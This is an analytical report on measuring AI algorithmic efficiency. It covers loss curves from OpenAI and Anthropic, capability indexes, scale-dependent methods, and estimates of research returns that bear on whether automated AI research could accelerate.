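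Post-training adds to the uncertainty because too little data on its compute is public to fit a trend. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early reasoning models gave roughly a 10-fold efficiency gain on GPQA and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A laboratory can introduce reasoning only once, so a gain of that kind is hard to convert into an annual rate. Davidson and colleagues (2023) put the gain from individual post-training techniques at 5- to 30-fold in most cases. Anthropic once estimated a 3-fold annual gain from post-training as a whole, but it called the estimate informal and did not explain it.

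### How much of the gain comes from better data?

DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, was released at the end of 2024, nearly six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had risen 10-fold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold between the two models. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with their fairly similar designs. DeepSeek-V3 activates only part of its network for each fragment of text and handles attention and word order differently, but such changes seem too small to explain a millionfold gain.

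Better data could account for much of the rest. The measurements compare the compute used by two finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of better training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on lightly curated web pages, whereas developers now spend heavily on filtered and synthetic data. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. Some of the measured gain in "algorithmic" efficiency may therefore come from higher spending on people who write and check training examples.

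Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make the gain look especially large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, a language model from 2018, with only 3 percent as much training compute. That is a 33-fold gain, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. If the largest model a laboratory has trained took 10^25 operations, distillation will help the laboratory match that model with fewer operations, but it won't make another run of 10^25 operations produce a better model. A forecast of self-improvement based on the falling compute needed for old capabilities could therefore overstate how fast the frontier would advance on fixed compute.

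The evidence that data explains most of the gain is incomplete. Some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data from their samples and still found fast progress. Ho and his co-authors once attributed most software progress to more efficient use of data, but their confidence intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. In support of the data explanation, Ho points out that capabilities rose over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than methods whose benefits appear only in larger training runs.

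Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it much more useful elsewhere. This would inflate estimates of software progress, because the compute needed to reach a benchmark score would fall faster than the compute needed for the ability it is meant to represent. Ho revises his view down only slightly for this reason, since some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

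### Capability indexes

Any estimate of this kind requires a capability measure that works over several generations of models. A single benchmark rarely does, because early models fail nearly all the questions and later ones answer nearly all of them. The ECI solves this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

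expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50 percent. A computer fits all the capabilities and difficulties together. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, explains, this puts models and benchmarks on a common scale even if each model has taken only some of the tests. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may have no useful benchmark in common, but models from the years between can link them.

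The ECI is still a weighted summary of whichever tests Epoch AI includes. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and Astra 164. Programming probably matters more to AI research than competition mathematics does, so the model with the higher overall ECI isn't necessarily the better research assistant.

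Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses the same method with different tests. According to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Relatively few results link the two sets of data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. For example, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports chart values that include an AECI of 174.6 for Fable 5.1. That is more than 10 points above the model's ECI. A tenfold increase in compute is worth 15 points on the ECI, but a forecaster cannot assume the same for the AECI.

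### OpenAI's loss curve and Anthropic's reply

Measuring progress by pretraining loss avoids having to choose benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers use such figures as a shared measure of progress. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities, including ones that nobody is testing for, come mainly from progress in predicting text. Loss also doesn't reach a maximum score as a benchmark does, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

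OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample from its own codebase, which it kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines for METR to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

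The ECI shows no acceleration of similar size, and it rose substantially in the earlier period, when the loss barely moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports that the ECI has risen faster since the first reasoning models and that this coincided with a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

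Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to using it to set a common limit on development. His main evidence was a series of models with nearly equal losses but very different capabilities, which 机器之心 lists from his charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
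| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, because OpenAI had not given it the same kind of reasoning training. A forecaster who measured efficiency by loss alone would see almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3.

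Loss still helps predict capability when models go through similar later training. Three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, and their AECI scores rose from 175.8 to 181.8 and then 186.3. Even in this period, a lower loss did not always mean a higher AECI. The August model had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower AECI (175.8 against 177.4).

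The losses in the table cannot be compared between companies, because OpenAI measured its models on its own code and each company divides text into fragments, called tokens, differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token will be 0.90 and 0.72.

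Developers can also change the pretraining loss without changing the finished product much. Kaplan mentions that the loss can depend on how the learning rate is lowered near the end of a run, on additional training objectives, and on whether the test data has a different format from the training data. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company subject to a limit on it could let it get worse at little commercial cost. A jump in the loss curve may therefore reflect a change in training procedure.

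The published numbers fit several explanations for OpenAI's sudden change of slope. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with more compute. If so, the rate since February reflects catching up and should fall again. Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it himself, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The early part of the curve may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

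METR has since offered a hypothesis for why the loss broke its trend when the capability indexes did not. It suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A reasoning model that uses its long outputs better can score higher without predicting text any better.

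The forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. From a loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in 2.5 to 4 months at the rate since February, but in 1.5 to 2.5 years at the earlier rate.

A lower loss can come from a larger training run or from better methods. Both slopes therefore measure growth in effective compute, which combines the two, rather than in algorithmic efficiency alone. To separate the two, a researcher has to know how much compute each model used.

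### Errors in public compute figures

Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply to that post, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26.

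Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, although compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. He gives no annual rate, but his claim about algorithmic progress can be compared with the estimates. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, efficiency contributes 44 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows 6-fold, it contributes 56 percent, and if it grows 10-fold, 62 percent. Kaplan's claim therefore fits the higher estimates, or a lower estimate combined with slower growth in compute. If training compute only doubled each year, a 3-fold efficiency gain would contribute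 61 percent.

Overestimating the compute used by recent models makes software progress look slower than it was. Suppose a 2024 model used 10^26 operations and outsiders believe a 2026 model matched it with 10^25. They will calculate a 10-fold gain in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. If the newer model used only a third of that compute, the gain was 30-fold, or 5.5-fold a year. Overestimating both models by the same factor would leave the calculated rate correct, and overestimating only the older one would make progress look too fast. The bias therefore depends on whether the errors have grown over time, and Anthropic has not released the figures for individual models that would show this.

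The same problem affects estimates that divide the growth of capability between compute and software. The leading models have recently gained about 14 ECI points a year. If training compute grew 4-fold a year, it would account for about 9 of those points, and the remaining 5 would correspond to an efficiency gain of 2.1-fold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the efficiency gain would be 4.3-fold, and if compute did not grow at all, it would be 8.6-fold. The same capability record is therefore consistent with much of the range in the table of estimates, depending on how fast one assumes compute grew. The slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute is also based on public compute figures, so better figures would change it as well.

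Differences between companies complicate the correction. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish acknowledges that it cannot see their data. If Anthropic is right, outsiders who estimate its compute by comparing its models' capabilities with those of other companies' models will overestimate it, and so underestimate the efficiency advantage they are trying to measure.

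Random errors in the compute figures tend to bias the estimated rate of software progress upwards. They make capability appear to depend less on compute than it does, so the fitted value of b is too small. Part of the effect of growing compute then appears as an effect of time, which makes c too large. Both errors increase c/b, and with it the estimated rate.

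## Would those savings continue if compute stopped growing?

Nearly all the evidence on software progress comes from years in which training compute was growing about fourfold a year. This matters because many better methods are scale-dependent improvements, which save a small fraction of the compute in a small training run and a much larger fraction in a large one. A laboratory that adopted one and then kept enlarging its training runs would have seen algorithmic efficiency rise every year until its compute stopped growing, even if its researchers had discovered nothing else.

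### Parallel and steeper lines

In the scaling law loss = floor + k × (training compute)^(−α), each training method has its own k and α. Suppose a new method reaches some loss with T operations and the old method needs T_old operations to reach the same loss. Setting the two formulas equal gives the efficiency gain:

T_old ÷ T = constant × T^(α_new ÷ α_old − 1)

If both methods have the same α, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The two methods then appear as parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. If the new method has a larger α, its line is steeper and the gain grows with T. With an α of 0.067 for the old method and 0.089 for the new one, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.1. If compute grows fourfold a year, the gain rises by nearly 60 percent a year without any further discoveries.

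These two values come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to explain Ho and colleagues' (2024) estimate that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This study is separate from Gundlach's work on inference compute.

### Taking a transformer apart

They started with a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Theirs had only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

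| Component | Comparison | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a workable range | Before each layer rather than after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters | AdamW rather than SGD | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which represents the order of the text | Rotary rather than sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | SwiGLU rather than GeLU | 1.17 |
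| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments over time | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to make a "Retro" transformer like those of 2017, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33. Multiplying the losses from reverting each component separately would have predicted a factor of 3.55. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one part of a well-matched system can exaggerate that part's contribution, so forecasters who multiply published gains will tend to overestimate the total.

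The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, in runs of about 10^15 operations. Published estimates for components the team did not test give further gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each fragment of text, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Together, these gains multiply to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

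The team then trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the fitted lines are extended to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much. The modern and Retro transformers had almost the same α (0.093 and 0.089), so the post-2017 refinements that the team tested seem to help about equally at every scale.

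A second scale-dependent improvement is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, the developer would increase both about 3.2-fold. The older rule's error wasted little compute at the scales Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but more as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published formulas rather than measuring it by training models.

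At 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer under the older rule, 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 to everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The full gain was 22,000-fold, so a factor of 6.5 is unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the three factors explain about 81 percent of the full gain. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose effects depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the explained part. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises the first version of the study, gives 91 percent for the larger runs of 2025.

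### Progress at a fixed scale

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman uses figures from that first version to compare history with what would have happened if compute had stayed fixed. As compute grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months (roughly 3.3-fold a year). With training runs held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months (roughly 1.9-fold a year). Cunningham and colleagues put the study's result at 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale.

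Even the slower rates may overstate future savings, because they include the switch to the transformer, which a laboratory can make only once. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves a gain of about 9.5-fold for all the later changes in the study, or about 1.5-fold a year over six years. That includes the benefit of the Chinchilla rule at 2023 scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates "maybe 10×" since 2018 from changes to the core learning algorithm, though it relies heavily on the same study. Neither figure covers better data or post-training, where much of the recent progress seems to have happened.

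Whether software efficiency appears to grow can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but it would remain about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, with no growth. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore keep reporting rapid software progress after the developer had stopped improving its software.

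### How reliable is the decomposition?

The estimated gains at frontier scale depend on a long extrapolation. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objects that it spans about five orders of magnitude, over which the scale dependence might itself change. Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed and varied the difference in α between the two designs by 25 percent in either direction. Their total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so the study supports that conclusion much better than any particular number.

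Poor tuning could also have made the LSTM look worse than it is. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published little on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap between the two. They note that researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly eliminated the difference.

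Other evidence suggests that the study understates scale dependence. It treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2-fold gain, but Tillman cites two papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with compute, though the papers disagree widely on its size. The gain from data filtering may instead shrink with compute. Tillman cites a study in which filtering helped small runs but hurt sufficiently large ones, so a laboratory could lose some of its past gains by scaling up.

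Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since there is little to reward when a model almost never succeeds. Tillman notes that small models also plateau at a lower level under this training, but he knows of no study that measures how the efficiency gain changes with compute. The lack of such a measurement is a serious gap for any forecast based on recent models.

The time needed to match GPT-2, a fixed and modest target, has fallen 700-fold, which is evidence against slow progress at small scale. Faster kernels account for some of that fall, but it still suggests that researchers can find large savings for small runs when they look for them.

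### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab addressed the same problem six months before the Gundlach study, in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter titled *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Josephson (2025) calls an innovation compute-independent if it already helps at small scales, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a large amount of compute. A compute-dependent innovation may even hurt when there is less compute. His team classified innovations partly by whether developers used them in models of all sizes or only in the largest ones, and tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

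Three compute-independent innovations (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of about 3.5 times on this small model. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, gave no gain in training efficiency. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem. It became valuable once models grew large enough for memory to limit them.

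Josephson estimates that the transformer's gain is 10- to 50-fold at large scale and guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99 percent of the cumulative historical gain. However, the transformer doesn't fit his definition of compute-dependent neatly. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer already beat the LSTM by a wide margin in tiny runs, and the margin then grew. Sorting innovations into two groups hides the difference between methods that are useless in small runs and methods that merely get better in large ones. This difference matters for a forecast because the first kind is much harder to discover with little compute.

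DeepSeek-V3 shows how far a developer can get with less compute than its competitors. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek's savings came from a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that uses less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic. Josephson points out that the most important of these were compute-dependent. DeepSeek had less compute than Meta, but enough for these methods to work.

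A laboratory with a fixed but very large stock of chips would be in a similar position. It could use any new method that works at its current scale, and would miss only the extra benefit from further growth. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, discusses how much past progress came from that extra benefit in a reply.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence counts against acceleration on fixed hardware. Forecasters often judge whether such acceleration is possible by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If growing compute has inflated the efficiency growth rate, they will overestimate how much progress research alone can produce.

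He illustrates this with invented numbers for a mixture-of-experts design that gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. A company that measured the design only at 10^25 would credit its researchers with a 4-fold gain, but the same discovery would have given only a 10 percent gain if compute had stayed at 10^20.

But Davidson argues that the error is small if the company measures progress often. If the design's benefit rises smoothly between his two points, it grows by about 30 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. A company that measured progress after a threefold increase would overstate the gain by only 13 percent.

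Davidson also gives a hypothetical example covering a whole year of improvements. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It can compare the two years' methods in two ways.

| Comparison | Operations with 2026 methods | Operations 2025 methods would need for the same result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2026 model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3-fold |
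| 2026 methods on 2025 compute | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5-fold |

The second comparison is the right one for fixed hardware. Davidson guesses that the rumoured gains of "10x/year" inside companies come from the first comparison. In his example, the correction lowers the growth rate by about 24 percent on a logarithmic scale, which could matter if a forecast is close to the threshold for acceleration. If the company compared models every three months, compute would grow only about 1.3-fold between them. Assuming improvements arrive evenly through the year, the total overstatement would fall from 33 percent to about 7 percent.

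Frequent comparisons help because they keep the baseline current. Once both the old and the new model use a mixture-of-experts design, the design's growing benefit no longer counts as new progress. Updating the baseline also avoids the error in the LSTM example, where an old baseline made an unchanged design appear to improve every year.

### What frequent measurement misses

Davidson's reply depends on a guess about how companies measure progress. It also does little to defend outside estimates that fit a single trend to a decade of models, since these don't update their baseline every few months. He could be right about companies' internal figures, and many public rates could still be inflated.

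Even perfect quarterly measurements would not show how much software gains depend on earlier growth in compute. Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, although it became very important for models the size of GPT-4. If a laboratory introduced it between two models trained three months apart, compute would hardly have changed, so Davidson's corrected comparison would count almost the whole gain as software progress. Yet the method would have been worth little without years of earlier growth in compute.

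Tillman describes possible software improvements as a series of pools, with new ones opening as compute grows. With fixed compute, researchers could keep drawing from the pools already open, but no new ones would open. Frequent measurement shows how fast they are drawing from the pools, but not how much is left. Tillman adds that, given this uncertainty, progress could also accelerate. For example, if developers first scaled up to 10^32 operations, an automated research workforce might find many improvements that nobody could have used at 10^27.

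Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of the limit. Instead of the usual C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, they consider

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 increases capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. Under the usual formula, capability would be 10,000 with A at 1,000.

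They also give a reason to doubt that progress would stop so abruptly. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If they had expected compute to stay fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs partly do already. The time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen, which is consistent with this.

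Ho observes that capabilities recently rose without much growth in training compute, which also suggests that developers have not exhausted the possible software savings. But developers had growing amounts of compute for experiments, so their progress doesn't show what would happen if all compute stopped growing.

### The data that would settle it

In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tillman and Davidson call for companies to release the relevant data. Davidson's corrected calculation requires knowing how the new methods perform with the previous model's compute, and how much compute the old methods would need to match that performance. Companies that draw scaling curves before their large runs may already have much of this information. Outsiders would also need the training compute of each released model, which Cunningham and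 colleagues list as the main missing input for estimating algorithmic efficiency since 2024.

To find out whether opportunities for software savings at fixed compute are running out, a company would have to test older methods too. It could train with the methods of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 at the same few levels of compute, including post-training, and publish the results for each level. If each year's methods brought a similar gain at a fixed level, software progress would not seem to depend on growing compute. If the gains shrank at each fixed level but stayed large at the frontier, growth in compute would probably have been creating the new opportunities. Even then, the results could understate how fast software would improve at fixed compute, because researchers had chosen their methods for larger runs.

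## When do software gains pay for the next round of gains?

Software improvements on fixed hardware can continue without speeding up. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and a new method halves the compute needed to run them. The laboratory can now run twice as many on the same chips, which doubles its research workforce. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next halving will take more work than the last. Progress will speed up if it takes less than twice as much work, and slow down if it takes more, even though the workforce keeps growing.

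Forecasters summarize the returns to software research in a single number, r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Most published estimates for software lie between about 0.8 and 4, and many of their ranges include 1.

### The growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

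dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of the additional researchers pursue ideas that others are already working on.

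The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a constant research effort would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate from the same effort by 29 percent. Tadepalli says AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of text. Earlier discoveries can also make later ones easier, so β measures the net effect.

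### Letting AI do the research

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and efficiency determines how many AI researchers those chips can run, then R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The condition for acceleration is therefore

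r = λ/β > 1

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold but cautions that the derivation treats thinking as the only input to research. Experiments also need compute, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) got divergent results from two models of how far AI labour could make up for a compute shortage.

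The best data come from research on computer chess, where λ is about 0.39 and β about 0.48. If AI research followed the same pattern, doubling the workforce would make progress 1.31 times as fast, but ideas would also become harder to find, which would multiply the speed by 0.72. The product is 0.94, so the growth rate would fall by about 6 percent with every doubling of efficiency. Efficiency would still rise without limit, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

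### A first doubling of twelve months

Suppose λ is 1, so β equals 1/r, and that the first doubling of efficiency under full automation takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 12, 13.8, 15.9, 18.4, 21.2 | 20.6 years |
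| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 6.3 years |
| 1.89 | 0.72 | 12, 8.7, 6.2, 4.5, 3.3 | 3.5 years |

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold, and the time this takes differs sixfold between the top and bottom rows. Early on, the difference is much harder to see. The second doubling takes 13.8 months at an r of 0.83 and 10.7 months at an r of 1.2. Two years after full automation, an observer with noisy measurements of efficiency could easily be unable to tell whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

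At an r of 1.89, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite:

12 + 8.7 + 6.2 + 4.5 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 43 months

Taken literally, this example implies infinite efficiency after 43 months, but real limits would intervene first. The sixth doubling would take 2.3 months, which is shorter than a three-month training run, and the twentieth would take about 18 hours. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, once AI has automated AI research, efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching effective limits. Twenty doublings is about 6 orders of magnitude, the low end of that range, so in this example the time needed to train and test models would probably become a constraint long before software reached those limits.

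The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed of growth also depends on λ. Each doubling takes 2^(λ × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With r still at 1.89 and the first doubling unchanged, lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 raises this factor from 0.72 to 0.88 and the sum of the doubling times from 43 months to 98. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a λ of 0.4.

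### Reading r from past growth

Nobody has observed a laboratory where AI does all the research on fixed chips, so forecasters estimate r from the record of human research. The calculation is simple if efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). This requires

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

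and therefore

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

If research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 8 months, r is 1.5. When effort grows steadily like this, cumulative research doubles every 12 months too, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

This ratio matters because, when AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, their research effort can grow only as fast as efficiency does. If human researchers sustained steady progress with effort that grew more slowly than efficiency, progress would speed up once AI systems took over the research. Progress would slow if human effort had to grow faster than efficiency to keep it steady.

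Most of the economy is far below the threshold. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research inputs grew by 5.15 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. Software research seems to have much higher returns, though the evidence is thinner.

### Published estimates

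The chess estimate is based on Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved steadily since 2013. Erdil and his co-authors converted each gain in playing strength into the additional computing time that would have produced the same gain, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing platform. They fitted λ and β directly instead of dividing growth rates, and got an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is about 1.1 standard errors below the threshold of 1.

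They had much less data for the other fields, with just one average rate of progress for each. They measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, then estimated r using Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and uses the data to narrow it. Before they added any data, their 90 percent range for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, counting papers about both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate was 1.89. For computer vision they got 1.26, lower than the earlier study's 1.44. The 90 percent range they report for language models lies above 1, but they stress that their ranges are very wide and overlap between fields, and that their estimates as a whole fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) put r for AI software between 1 and 4.

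| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Erdil and colleagues | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess, Erdil and colleagues | Tests run | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
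| Reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | Wide |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | Wide, but above 1 |
| AI software, Eth and Davidson | Several | 1–4 | |

SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Of the ranges that Erdil and colleagues report, only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it are especially weak. The researchers assumed that the solvers' efficiency doubled every two years, a rate they inferred from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, together with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

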